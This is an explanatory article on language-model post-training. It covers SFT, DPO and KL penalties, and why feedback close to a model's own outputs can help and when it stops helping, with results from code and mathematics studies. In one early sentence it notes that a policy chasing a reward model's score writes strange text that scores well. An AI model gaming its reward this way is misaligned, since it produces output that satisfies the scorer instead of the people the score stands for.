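# Training language models on feedback close to their own outputs: why it can work better, and where closeness stops helping

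## How models learn from feedback, and four meanings of "close to the model's own outputs"

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing. The resulting model has wide knowledge but may not answer a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a model that follows "What is the capital of France?" with more questions, about Germany and Italy. A second stage, called post-training, uses feedback to turn the model into an assistant. People or other programs write good answers for the model to imitate, correct the model's own answers, or compare two answers and mark the better one.

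Some researchers argue that feedback works best when it requires only a small change to what the model already writes. On this view, a corrected version of the model's own essay is better training material than a superb essay by someone else. The evidence is mixed, partly because "close to the model's own outputs" has at least four meanings, and an answer can be close in one sense but far in another.

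### The probability of an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. It writes one token at a time. At each step it spreads probability over its whole vocabulary, depending on the prompt and on what it has written so far. The probability of a full answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the steps:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

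Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The distribution $\pi_\theta$ is called the "policy", a term from reinforcement learning.

A hypothetical model is asked "What is 17 × 24?" The right answer is 408, but the model's most common response is "The answer is 418." For simplicity, each word or number counts as one token, and we ignore punctuation. The model gives "The" a probability of 0.5 as the first token, then 0.8 to "answer", 0.9 to "is" and 0.5 to "418". The product is 0.18, so the model gives this response about 18% of the time.

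Products of many small probabilities are awkward to work with, so researchers take logarithms. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0, one with probability 0.5 has 0.69, and one with probability 0.002 has 6.2. The surprisal of an answer is the sum of its tokens' surprisals. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token. A perplexity of 6 means that the average surprisal is the same as if each token had been picked at random from six equally likely tokens.

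| Answer to "What is 17 × 24?" | Probability | Total surprisal | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual answer: "The answer is 418." | 0.18 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Corrected answer: "The answer is 408." | 0.0007 | 7.2 | 6.1 |
| Worked answer: "17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, so 408." | 0.09 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Textbook answer: "Four hundred and eight, by the distributive law." | 0.000000003 | 19.7 | 11.8 |

The corrected answer differs from the usual one only in its last token, but the model gives "408" a probability of 0.002 there. In the worked answer, the opening "17" has a probability of 0.3, and each of the other eleven tokens has a probability of 0.9 because each step makes the next one easy to predict.

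Whether the worked answer is more likely than the usual one depends on the measure. The usual answer has twice the probability because it is short, but the worked answer has lower perplexity because its tokens are more predictable on average. Two papers that both select "likely" answers can therefore select different ones.

*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) also uses a token's rank, which is one plus the number of tokens to which the model gives a strictly higher probability at that position. Suppose that after "The answer is" the invented model puts almost all its probability on three tokens: 418 at 0.5, 398 at 0.498 and 408 at 0.002. Then "408" has a high surprisal but ranks third in a vocabulary of many thousands. In the textbook answer, "distributive" might have ten times that probability but rank twentieth, because many other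 words could follow "by the".

### How far a model has moved

Surprisal describes one answer. To compare two whole distributions, such as a model before and after training, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The formula averages, over answers drawn from $P$, how much more log-probability $P$ gives each answer than $Q$ does. The value is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes the value, though people call it a distance, and the order matters a good deal in practice. The three candidates after "The answer is" show why.

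| | 418 | 398 | 408 | KL(new ‖ old) | KL(old ‖ new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.5 | 0.498 | 0.002 | | |
| After a run that teaches 408 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 5.27 | 2.28 |
| After a run that collapses onto 418 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.68 | 2.75 |

KL(new ‖ old) puts the model that learned the right number almost eight times as far from the old model as the collapsed model, which now repeats the wrong number. KL(old ‖ new) puts the collapsed model further away. The two measures differ because each averages over the distribution written first. KL(new ‖ old) is large when the new model puts probability on outputs the old one almost never produced, while KL(old ‖ new) is large when the new model puts very little probability on outputs the old one often produced.

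### Imitating answers and scoring answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest use of feedback. The developer supplies a target answer for each prompt, and training lowers the answer's total surprisal under the policy. The loss covers only the answer's tokens. At each position, the pull on the target token's raw score has size $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability, so less likely tokens get a stronger pull. In the corrected answer, the pull on "is" has size 0.1 and the pull on "408" has size 0.998.

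In reinforcement learning the policy writes the answers itself. Something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. A program can score arithmetic. For tone or helpfulness there is no such program, so developers collect preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. They then need a rule that turns comparisons into scores, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score $r$, and that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

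$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred, and a response that leads by 2 has an 88 percent chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change them. A reward model is a network whose scores fit a set of human comparisons under this rule.

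A policy that chases a reward model's score without restraint soon writes strange text that scores well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard remedy as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before training and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. They give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy among answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from shrinking to a single high-scoring answer per prompt.

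This problem has an exact solution, in which $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The optimal policy is the old one reweighted by score, so an answer's starting probability matters even under perfect training. The invented model gives the wrong answer, "The answer is 418", 250 times the probability of the corrected one, "The answer is 408". In the optimal policy, the corrected answer becomes more likely than the wrong one only if its score is higher by more than $5.5\beta$ (the logarithm of 250, times $\beta$). The worked answer, which is also correct, needs a lead of only $0.65\beta$.

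Lambert shows that minimising the SFT loss is the same as minimising KL(target ‖ policy), or forward KL, with the training data as the target. Maximising the reinforcement-learning objective is the same as minimising KL(policy ‖ target), or reverse KL, with $\pi^*$ as the target. Forward KL pushes the policy to give some probability to every answer that has some under the target, while reverse KL lets the policy settle on one good way of answering, provided it avoids answers that are unlikely under the target.

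### Direct preference optimization

Sampling answers and training a reward model are both expensive. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without either. Rafailov and colleagues start from the exact solution above and solve it for the score:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley–Terry rule uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. It cancels. Take $y_c$ for the chosen answer and $y_r$ for the rejected one, and write the scores that the policy implies for them as

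$$s_c = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}, \qquad s_r = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

What remains is a loss on the policy's own probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(s_c - s_r)\big]$$

The implied score $s_c$ measures how much training has raised the chosen answer's probability, and $s_r$ does the same for the rejected answer. The loss falls when $s_c$ rises relative to $s_r$, but it does not determine how high either probability is.

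The gradient of this loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(s_r - s_c)\; \nabla_\theta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}\right]$$

Training moves the model's parameters against the gradient, so the term with the fraction raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. If two answers open with the same words, those words contribute equally to the top and bottom of the fraction and cancel. For the pair "The answer is 408" and "The answer is 418", the whole update comes from the final number.

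The factor with $\sigma$ is a weight between 0 and 1. It is large when the implied scores rank the pair wrongly and shrinks as the ranking is corrected. When training begins, the policy equals the reference model, so both implied scores are zero and every pair has a weight of one half. The weight also shrinks slowly. With $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that has doubled the chosen answer's probability and halved the rejected one's has a weight of 0.47. Rafailov and colleagues still found the factor necessary, because a version without it could make the model degenerate.

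The remaining factor, $\beta$, scales the step. It also appears inside the weight, so with a larger $\beta$ the weight drops after the model has moved less far from the reference model.

### On-policy and off-policy data

In strict reinforcement-learning usage, data is on-policy if the model generated it with its current weights. Lambert notes that people who work on preference training use the word more loosely, for answers from the same edition of the model, such as the checkpoint just before preference training starts. Off-policy data is everything else, including answers from people, other models, or a much older version of the same model.

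DPO has fallen between on-policy and off-policy training since its first paper. The original method was to sample both answers in each pair from the reference model and have people label them. This data is on-policy throughout training in the loose sense, but in the strict sense only on the first step, before the policy has moved away from the reference model. Many users prefer to download existing pairs, which may be unlike anything the reference model has written. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen answers, which brings it closer to the source of the data.

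Text is on-policy if the model itself generated it, even if that text is unlikely under the model. For example, the invented model writes "The answer is 408" only about once in 1,400 tries, but the answer is on-policy when it does. Text from another source can also be more likely under the model than the model's own samples are. The average surprisal of a source's text under the model equals the source's entropy (its own unpredictability) plus KL(source ‖ model), so a very repetitive source can have a lower average surprisal than the model's own samples. Whether a realistic number of samples includes the answers worth learning is the problem of coverage.

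### Four meanings of closeness

Papers that recommend staying close to the model's outputs may mean any of these:

- (a) Likely answer: the policy gives the answer a high probability, or a low perplexity.
- (b) Small edit: the answer differs in only a few tokens from one that the model wrote.
- (c) Similar pair: the two answers in a preference pair resemble each other, whoever wrote them.
- (d) Small shift: training leaves the model's distribution near where it started, usually in KL divergence from the reference model.

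Edit distance and probability rank the answers to the multiplication prompt differently. "The answer is 408" is the smallest possible edit to the model's usual answer, but it is 250 times less likely. The worked answer is a large edit because it shares almost no wording with the usual one, yet the model often writes it unprompted. A developer who picks training targets by edit distance will therefore choose the corrected answer, while one who picks by probability or perplexity will choose the worked answer.

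Similarity within a pair is independent of both. "Four hundred and eight, by the distributive law" and "Four hundred and nine, by the distributive law" differ by one word, yet the model would be unlikely to produce the correct one in a hundred million tries. The usual answer and the worked answer are both likely and could both come from the model itself, but they hardly resemble each other.

The size of the shift depends on the number of training steps, the learning rate and $\beta$ as well as on the data. It has an exact link to probability in one case. If training makes the model give the same answer to a prompt every time, KL(new ‖ old) on that prompt equals the answer's surprisal under the old model, which is 2.4 for the worked answer, 7.2 for the corrected one and 19.7 for the textbook one. Likely targets therefore allow smaller shifts, but the smallest, 1.7, comes from training the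 model to always give a wrong answer, "The answer is 418". The link also holds only for the prompt in question. Because all prompts share the same weights, an update that teaches the model to answer "408" here may or may not change its answers to other sums.

Researchers often combine several of these meanings without distinguishing them. For instance, in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) attribute the gain from training on minimally edited programs to the programs' lower perplexity and to a smaller adjustment of the weights. Their argument therefore involves three kinds of closeness, measured by the size of the edit, the perplexity of the text and the change in the weights.

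So the question is which kind of closeness helps, how, and up to what point. Closeness must stop helping somewhere, because an answer identical to what the model already writes adds nothing. Yang and colleagues found such a limit when they fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematical reasoning written by different teacher models. Text from the teacher Magistral-Small had an average surprisal of 0.55 per token and led to a score of 47.6 on mathematics tests. Text from Qwen-3-8B was less likely, at 0.65, but led to a higher score of 52.0. Text from GPT-OSS-20B was much less likely, at 1.36, and led to a score of only 42.7.

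Practice has also changed. Lambert reports that the Tülu 3 team, which released an openly documented model in 2024, wanted some of the answers in its preference pairs to come from the model it was training. A year later, the Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 teams took both answers from other models, one strong and one weak, on the theory that the difference between the answers matters more than which models wrote them.

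Which training data works better can also depend on the starting model. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-Based LM*, ran DPO on several models, once with fresh samples from the model itself and once with a fixed public set of other models' answers. The same scoring model labeled both. They then measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to reference answers, correcting for length. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through extensive post-training, rose from 24.6 percent to 34.0 with its own samples and to 27.7 with the public set. A version of Zephyr that had only been through supervised fine-tuning improved more with the public set, rising from 8.1 percent to 20.8, compared with 13.7 with its own samples.

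## Training on corrected versions of the model's own answers

A model that gets a task wrong can learn from a reference answer from another source or from a corrected version of its own attempt. In 2023, Chen and colleagues argued for the corrected version and tested the idea on short computer programs. They reasoned that the model should already be fairly likely to produce a lightly edited version of its own answer, so learning it should require only a small change to the model. A correction also targets a mistake that this particular model makes, which a reference program does only by chance.

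Their second motive was scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on work that people find hard to do themselves. Describing a bug is often easier than fixing it, since a fix may mean restructuring the program, looking things up and testing the result. If descriptions are enough, people can improve a model by judging its outputs instead of writing demonstrations.

### From a failing program to a training target

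The experiment used CodeGen-Mono 6.1B, an open code-writing model with about six billion weights. The tasks came from Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP), a set of 974 exercises for beginning programmers. Each has a description, a reference solution and three automatic tests. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The model writes 30 programs for each task. On 321 tasks none of the 30 passes the tests, and only these tasks continue.
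2. An annotator looks at up to ten of the failing programs, picks one that seems easy to correct, and writes one to four sentences on what is wrong and how to fix it. The instructions forbid whole lines of code.
3. A second model, the corrector, reads the task, the failing program and the feedback, and writes corrected programs.
4. The tests filter the corrections, and only programs that pass remain.
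5. The researchers fine-tune the original model to produce the corrected program from the task description alone.

One task asks for the sum of the three lowest positive numbers in a list. The model's program sorts the list and adds up the first three, which gives the wrong sum if the list contains zero or negative numbers. The feedback describes this error, and the correction adds one line that removes those numbers before sorting and keeps the model's other lines unchanged.

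When the researchers prompted CodeGen-Mono with feedback, only 2% of its corrections passed, so they fine-tuned a separate copy as the corrector. They used 44 tasks for which annotators had also written the corrected program, with as few edits as possible. On 128 other tasks, 19% of the corrector's programs passed, and it found at least one working correction for 78 tasks (61%). The researchers put one working program from each of those 78 tasks into the final training set.

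The 61% matters because the original model had failed all 30 attempts at each of these tasks, so training it only on its own successful samples would have provided no targets for them.

The saving in human effort is less clear. People gave feedback on 172 tasks and also wrote programs as demonstrations for 44 of them. There are no separate timings for code, but *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) reports timings for summaries of Reddit posts. Annotators took an average of 183 seconds to write feedback on a summary, 196 to write an ideal summary from scratch, and only 62 to choose the better of two.

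### The results on code

Chen and colleagues tested every version of the model on the same 100 held-out tasks. Pass@1 is the chance that a single program passes all the tests, and pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten does.

| Training targets | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26% | 59% |
| MBPP reference solutions | 22% | 63% |
| Corrections written by people | 33% | 68% |
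| Corrections written by the trained corrector | 36% | 68% |
| Corrections by InstructGPT, prompted with one example | 19% | 55% |
| Corrections by InstructGPT, prompted with two examples | 25% | 59% |

With 100 tasks, the standard error of a pass rate can reach about 5 points, so the 3-point gap between the two successful kinds of correction is weak evidence that either is better. The 14-point gap between the corrector's programs and the reference solutions is a little over two standard errors of the difference, even if we treat the two pass rates as independent. Both models faced the same tasks, which usually makes a comparison more precise. The tuning also slightly favoured the reference solutions, because the researchers searched for the best training settings for them and then reused those settings for the corrector's programs.

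To explain the gap, they measured the perplexity of each program under the untrained model. The distributions for the reference solutions and both successful kinds of correction looked similar, but the reference solutions included more programs with a perplexity of 100 or higher. They took this as evidence that training on the corrections adjusts the weights less, but they did not measure the adjustment.

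The experiment covers only tasks on which the model was already nearly right, so it doesn't show what happens when the model's whole approach is wrong. Annotators chose attempts that were easy to fix, and the researchers dropped any correction whose edit distance was half the program's length or more. Of the 321 failed tasks, 195 had a usable correction.

The InstructGPT results are harder to fit into the argument because starting from the model's own programs was not enough. InstructGPT, a stronger OpenAI model, also corrected CodeGen-Mono's own failing programs, yet training on those corrections did not improve the model. Using more of them, from as many as 200 tasks, gave modest gains that still fell short of 36%. Chen and colleagues point to the quality of the feedback. In a sample of 50 comments, InstructGPT wrongly approved the program or found nothing to fix in 14%, and human comments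 addressed more bugs. The final model, though, is trained only on corrected programs that pass the tests, not on the feedback. Poor feedback could still matter if it led InstructGPT to rewrite programs from scratch in its own style, but the perplexity comparison left out InstructGPT's corrections, so it can't test this explanation.

### Why likely tokens give small updates

The step from likely answers to small updates rests on the rule that supervised fine-tuning pushes a target token's raw score up with a strength of one minus the token's probability. That rule follows from the way a model turns its raw scores, called logits, into probabilities. A token $j$ with logit $z_j$ gets the probability

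$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

If the target token is $k$, the loss at that position is its surprisal:

$$\ell = -\log p_k = -z_k + \log \sum_i e^{z_i}$$

The derivative of the last term with respect to any logit $z_j$ is $p_j$. The term $-z_k$ contributes a further $-1$ for the target token only. So

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_j} = p_j \quad \text{for } j \neq k$$

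Training moves against this gradient, so it pushes the target's logit up with strength $1 - p_k$ and the other logits down with the same total strength.

Suppose a model writes a faulty 100-token program and gives each token a probability of 0.95. A correction keeps 97 of these tokens and replaces the other three with tokens that each have a probability of 0.01. A reference solution is also 100 tokens long, but it uses different variable names and a different order of steps. The model gives 70 of the solution's tokens a probability of 0.9 each and the other 30 a probability of 0.2 each.

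| Training target | Sum of pushes | Part from unlikely tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The faulty program itself | 5.0 | 0 | 1.05 |
| The correction | 7.8 | 3.0 | 1.21 |
| The reference solution | 31.0 | 24.0 | 1.74 |

Training on the correction produces a gradient on the logits a quarter as large as training on the reference solution does, and more than a third of it falls on the three tokens where the model went wrong. Most of the reference solution's gradient falls on names and ordering, which are unrelated to the error.

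The same formula shows why a target can be too likely. If the model gave every token of a program a probability of 0.999, the pushes would add up to 0.1 and training would change almost nothing. The faulty program has the smallest sum in the table, and training on it would only reinforce the fault. All the new information in the correction is in three tokens to which the model gives very low probabilities, and the push on each is close to the maximum. Training on the correction avoids large pushes on the other tokens.

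These sums do not directly determine how much the weights change. All tokens share the same weights, so gradients from different examples can add up or cancel out. AdamW, a common optimizer, also divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so consistently smaller gradients do not produce proportionally smaller steps.

Scheurer and colleagues (2023) measured what had only been inferred from the code experiment, and found the opposite. They fine-tuned GPT-3 either on summaries that a model had revised after human feedback or on summaries that people had written from scratch. The revised summaries were more likely under GPT-3, with an average surprisal of 1.37, compared with 1.61 for the human-written ones. Training on the revisions changed the model more, although the researchers had expected the opposite. KL(new ‖ old) was 1.10 after training on revisions and 0.55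 after training on human-written summaries, and KL(old ‖ new) was 0.60 and 0.12. The unrevised summaries had the lowest surprisal, 1.19, and training on them also changed the model more than training on the human-written ones.

Lower surprisal did not guarantee a smaller shift here, but this is only one measurement, taken on text that the models wrote without a prompt, so the shift on summaries may have been different. The summaries also came from an instruction-tuned relative of GPT-3 rather than the model being trained, because OpenAI did not let customers fine-tune that relative. Model-written summaries may share a consistent style, so their small effects on the trained model add up, while the styles of 31 human annotators partly cancel out.

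### Whether the corrected answer must be the model's own

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) first used the method on summaries, in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*. They wrote feedback on 100 summaries themselves and trained GPT-3 on the revisions. Judges preferred the trained model's summaries to those by Reddit users 51% of the time, compared with 44% when the model was trained on the unrevised summaries. Each figure has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The researchers did not test training on human-written summaries.

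The larger study in 2023 used 5,000 posts and better human summaries. The model trained on revisions had a win rate of 31.3% against the human summaries, and the model trained on human summaries had 28.9%, with standard errors of 1.7 points. In a second round of judging, the rates were 36.0% and 35.4%. Any advantage from training on revisions is therefore small. Still, the revisions did no worse as training targets, even though the human summaries were generally better texts.

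In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) asked GPT-4 to correct a model's answers by copying the correct parts and changing as little as possible of the rest. They trained each model on corrections of its own answers and, separately, on corrections of another model's answers, to see whether it matters whose text is edited. These are the accuracies of Mistral-7B on the tasks it was trained for: two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH algebra), one of common-sense questions (ECQA), and two of programming exercises.

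| Training targets | GSM8K | Algebra | ECQA | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference answers | 43.4 | 20.6 | 68.0 | 27.6 | 32.3 |
| Corrections of Mistral's answers | 56.2 | 31.4 | 69.9 | 35.4 | 40.9 |
| Corrections of Llama 2's answers | 54.7 | 29.7 | 70.9 | 36.4 | 42.7 |
| GPT-4's own answers | 59.7 | 30.2 | 72.2 | 35.4 | 36.5 |

Training on corrections worked better than training on the human answers on all five datasets, but it hardly mattered whose answers GPT-4 had corrected. Mistral learned slightly more from corrections of its own answers on the two mathematics datasets and slightly less on the other three.

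Ren and colleagues attribute the gains to low perplexity, and one of their experiments supports this fairly directly. They had GPT-4 paraphrase its own answers, then sorted the versions by perplexity under Mistral. On algebra, training on the lower-perplexity versions (2.1) gave 30.3% accuracy, while training on the higher-perplexity versions (4.7) gave 23.1%. But in the table, perplexity does not predict the order among the three sets of model-written answers. Corrections of Mistral's own answers had an average perplexity of 2.5, compared with 3.8 for GPT-4's answers, yet each set did better on two of the five tasks and they tied on the fifth. Avoiding very unlikely text seems to matter more than getting as close as possible to the model's own outputs.

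### Newer studies on mathematics

Beginners' programming exercises are now too easy to test models well, and recent work on the same question mostly uses mathematics. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) narrowed the correction to a single step. They started with about 4,500 hard problems, most of which Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 64 or 128 attempts. The model compared its failed solution with a reference solution, found the first wrong step and wrote a replacement. The replacement was usually under 200 tokens long, while the solutions averaged nearly 7,000.

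The researchers kept 1,076 problems that the model solved at least once in 32 tries when continuing from the new step. They fine-tuned the model on the correct opening of its own solution plus the new step, then applied reinforcement learning. The last column below is the unweighted average of scores on four competition test sets. For two of these, the score is based on single attempts. For the other two, a problem counts as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds.

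| Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning | IMO-AnswerBench | Four test sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5 | 32.0 |
| Reference solutions | 11.6 | 21.2 |
| Own solutions, rewritten in full | 15.5 | 28.7 |
| Own solutions, one step replaced | 25.6 | 34.9 |

Training on the single-step corrections scored 14 points higher than training on the reference solutions on both measures, mostly because the reference solutions made the model worse. Compared with no fine-tuning, the corrections added only two or three points, and the IMO-AnswerBench test had just 40 problems.

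The single-step corrections were also the most likely targets under the original model, followed by the full rewrites, then solutions by the model DeepSeek-R1, and finally the reference solutions. Performance after fine-tuning closely followed this order, but the researchers caution that the link may not be causal. One reason for doubt is that text the model had written itself could help or hurt, depending on its place in the solution. Adding the rest of the model's successful solution to the target cut the number of problems it could solve from 202 to 111 out of 235. The researchers suspect that copying a full solution narrows what the model will explore later. Leaving out the correct opening, which the model had also written, lowered the number solved to 162.

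Most of the information in these corrections came from the reference solutions. The model solved 80 of 334 very hard problems at least once when it continued from a step it had corrected with the reference in view. It solved 47 when it had corrected the step without the reference, and 29 when it continued from the original wrong step.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, let the model rewrite whole solutions. The model first tried each of about 48,000 problems ten times without help. If it failed, it read an expert's solution and solved the problem again in its own words. The expert's solution became the training target only if that failed too. After ordinary fine-tuning on this mixture, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 30.3% on five mathematics tests, compared with 23.2% after training on the expert solutions alone. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 19.1%, compared with 11.4%.

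Most of the gain in closeness came from problems that the models could already solve. On those, Qwen's own solutions had an average log-probability of −83, compared with −184 for the expert's. On harder problems, where Qwen needed help, its retold solutions averaged −259, compared with −281 for the expert's, so retelling brought them only slightly closer to what the model would have written.

The same study also tested the gradient argument without changing the data. It used dynamic fine-tuning, which multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability. The push on the target then has strength $p(1-p)$ rather than $1-p$, so a token with a probability of 0.01 gets a push of 0.0099 rather than 0.99. On the unaltered expert solutions, this raised Qwen's score from 23.2% to 36.6%, a larger gain than rewriting gave. Strong pushes from very unlikely tokens apparently caused much of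 the damage. In principle, weakening them also makes errors harder to correct, because the tokens that repair an error are often unlikely too.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, ran the *Mind the Gap* method on three other models and found that rewriting gave no such advantage in average scores on mathematics tests.

| Model | Untrained | Original demonstrations | *Mind the Gap* rewrites | Trained rewriter |
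|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 12.4 | 15.4 | 12.9 | 15.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.9 | 21.8 | 20.3 | 21.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.6 | 15.4 | 14.6 | 16.5 |

The original demonstrations taught all three models more mathematics than the self-written targets did, but they also reduced the models' general ability more. Wang and colleagues argue that such rewrites are less close to the model's own outputs than they seem. The model writes them with the expert's solution in the prompt but is trained on them with only the question, and a sentence that is likely given the solution can be quite unlikely without it. They therefore used reinforcement learning to train a rewriter to favour solutions that are likely given the question alone. Its targets, in the last column, nearly matched the demonstrations on two models and beat them on the third. The method also rewarded variety and used a stronger model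 to check the reasoning, so likelihood may not explain all of the improvement.

The two studies reached different results with the same method, and a plausible reason is that their demonstrations were not equally useful. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, expert solutions raised Qwen's score by less than two points and lowered Llama's by four. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations raised every model's score by three to five points. The older results fit this pattern. Reference programs lowered CodeGen-Mono's pass rate, and corrections did much better. Human answers raised Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K by only 2 points, and corrections of its own answers added another 13. On ECQA, human answers raised it by 18 points, and corrections added only 2. Part of the pattern arises because a weak result from demonstrations is easier to beat. Still, it suggests that a developer who already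 has demonstrations could fine-tune on them as an inexpensive first check, then pay for corrections if the model barely improves or gets worse.

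## Why nearby targets change the model less and preserve its abilities

Training a model on a new task often damages its earlier abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting when the loss is severe. In the mathematics experiments just described, the demonstrations the model learned the most from also reduced its general ability the most. A newer argument for staying close to a model's own outputs is that it limits this damage. Closeness here means that training shifts the model's output distribution only slightly.

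### The nearest distribution that solves a task

Most tasks have many right answers, so many different models would score 100% on them. Suppose a model solves a problem with algebra in 20% of its attempts and with trial and error in 5%, and writes the textbook's solution about once in a million attempts. Each policy below is right every time, but their distances from the old model vary widely. The distances are KL divergences in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

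| What the new model writes | KL(new ‖ old) |
|---|---|
| Algebra 80% of the time, trial and error 20% | 1.39 |
| Algebra every time | 1.61 |
| Trial and error every time | 3.00 |
| The textbook's solution every time | 13.8 |

The policy in the first row keeps the old model's four-to-one ratio between the two methods. A developer can get this policy by sampling from the old model and discarding the wrong answers. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that, of all distributions with perfect accuracy, this filtering always gives the one nearest to the old model's.

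Let $S$ be the set of correct answers and $p$ the probability that the old model $\pi_0$ gives one of them. A new policy $q$ that is always right puts all its probability on $S$. For any correct answer $y$, the old probability is $\pi_0(y) = p\,\pi_0(y \mid S)$, where $\pi_0(y \mid S)$ is the answer's share among correct samples. Therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_{y \in S} q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p\,\pi_0(y \mid S)} = \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid S)\big) + \log\frac{1}{p}$$

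Only the first term depends on $q$, and it is zero only when $q$ is the filtered distribution. The smallest possible shift is therefore $\log(1/p)$. It is 0.11 nats when the model succeeds 90% of the time, 1.39 when it succeeds a quarter of the time, and 6.9 when it succeeds once in a thousand attempts. Accepting some errors makes the shift smaller. In the example, where $p = 1/4$, the nearest policy with 90% accuracy is 0.95 nats away, so the last ten points of accuracy account for almost a third of the distance.

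The derivation uses KL(new ‖ old). The opposite direction, KL(old ‖ new), is infinite if the new model is always right, because the old model assigns some probability to wrong answers and the new model assigns them none. Trained models still make mistakes, so researchers can measure a finite value. For any fixed accuracy below 100%, the same reweighting of the old model's answers minimises both divergences, although their values can be very different.

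Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward repeats the filtering in small steps, each time on samples from the updated model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this process ends at the perfect policy nearest to the starting model, among those the model can represent. The proof relies on conditions that neural networks do not generally meet, so it explains why reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the starting model but does not guarantee this for a real language model. SFT has no such tendency, and if its targets all come from the textbook, it pulls the model towards the last row of the table.

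### Experiments linking the shift to forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use. For SFT on mathematics and chemistry, the targets were correct solutions from two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. For reinforcement learning, they used group relative policy optimization (GRPO) without a KL penalty. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. They then tested the models on six benchmarks of abilities the original model already had, including common sense, factual knowledge and coding.

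The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs. With reinforcement learning, scores on the older benchmarks hardly changed as accuracy on the new task rose, but with SFT they fell. They fell most sharply when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses. OpenVLA 7B, a robot model, showed the same difference. It learned to pick up a can in simulation, and the researchers measured forgetting by testing how well it could still open and close drawers.

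To find out what predicts forgetting, researchers used a task small enough to repeat hundreds of times. They trained a small network to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so the task had many perfect solutions. Some SFT runs labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while others used two labels for each group. The researchers measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on the clothing pictures.

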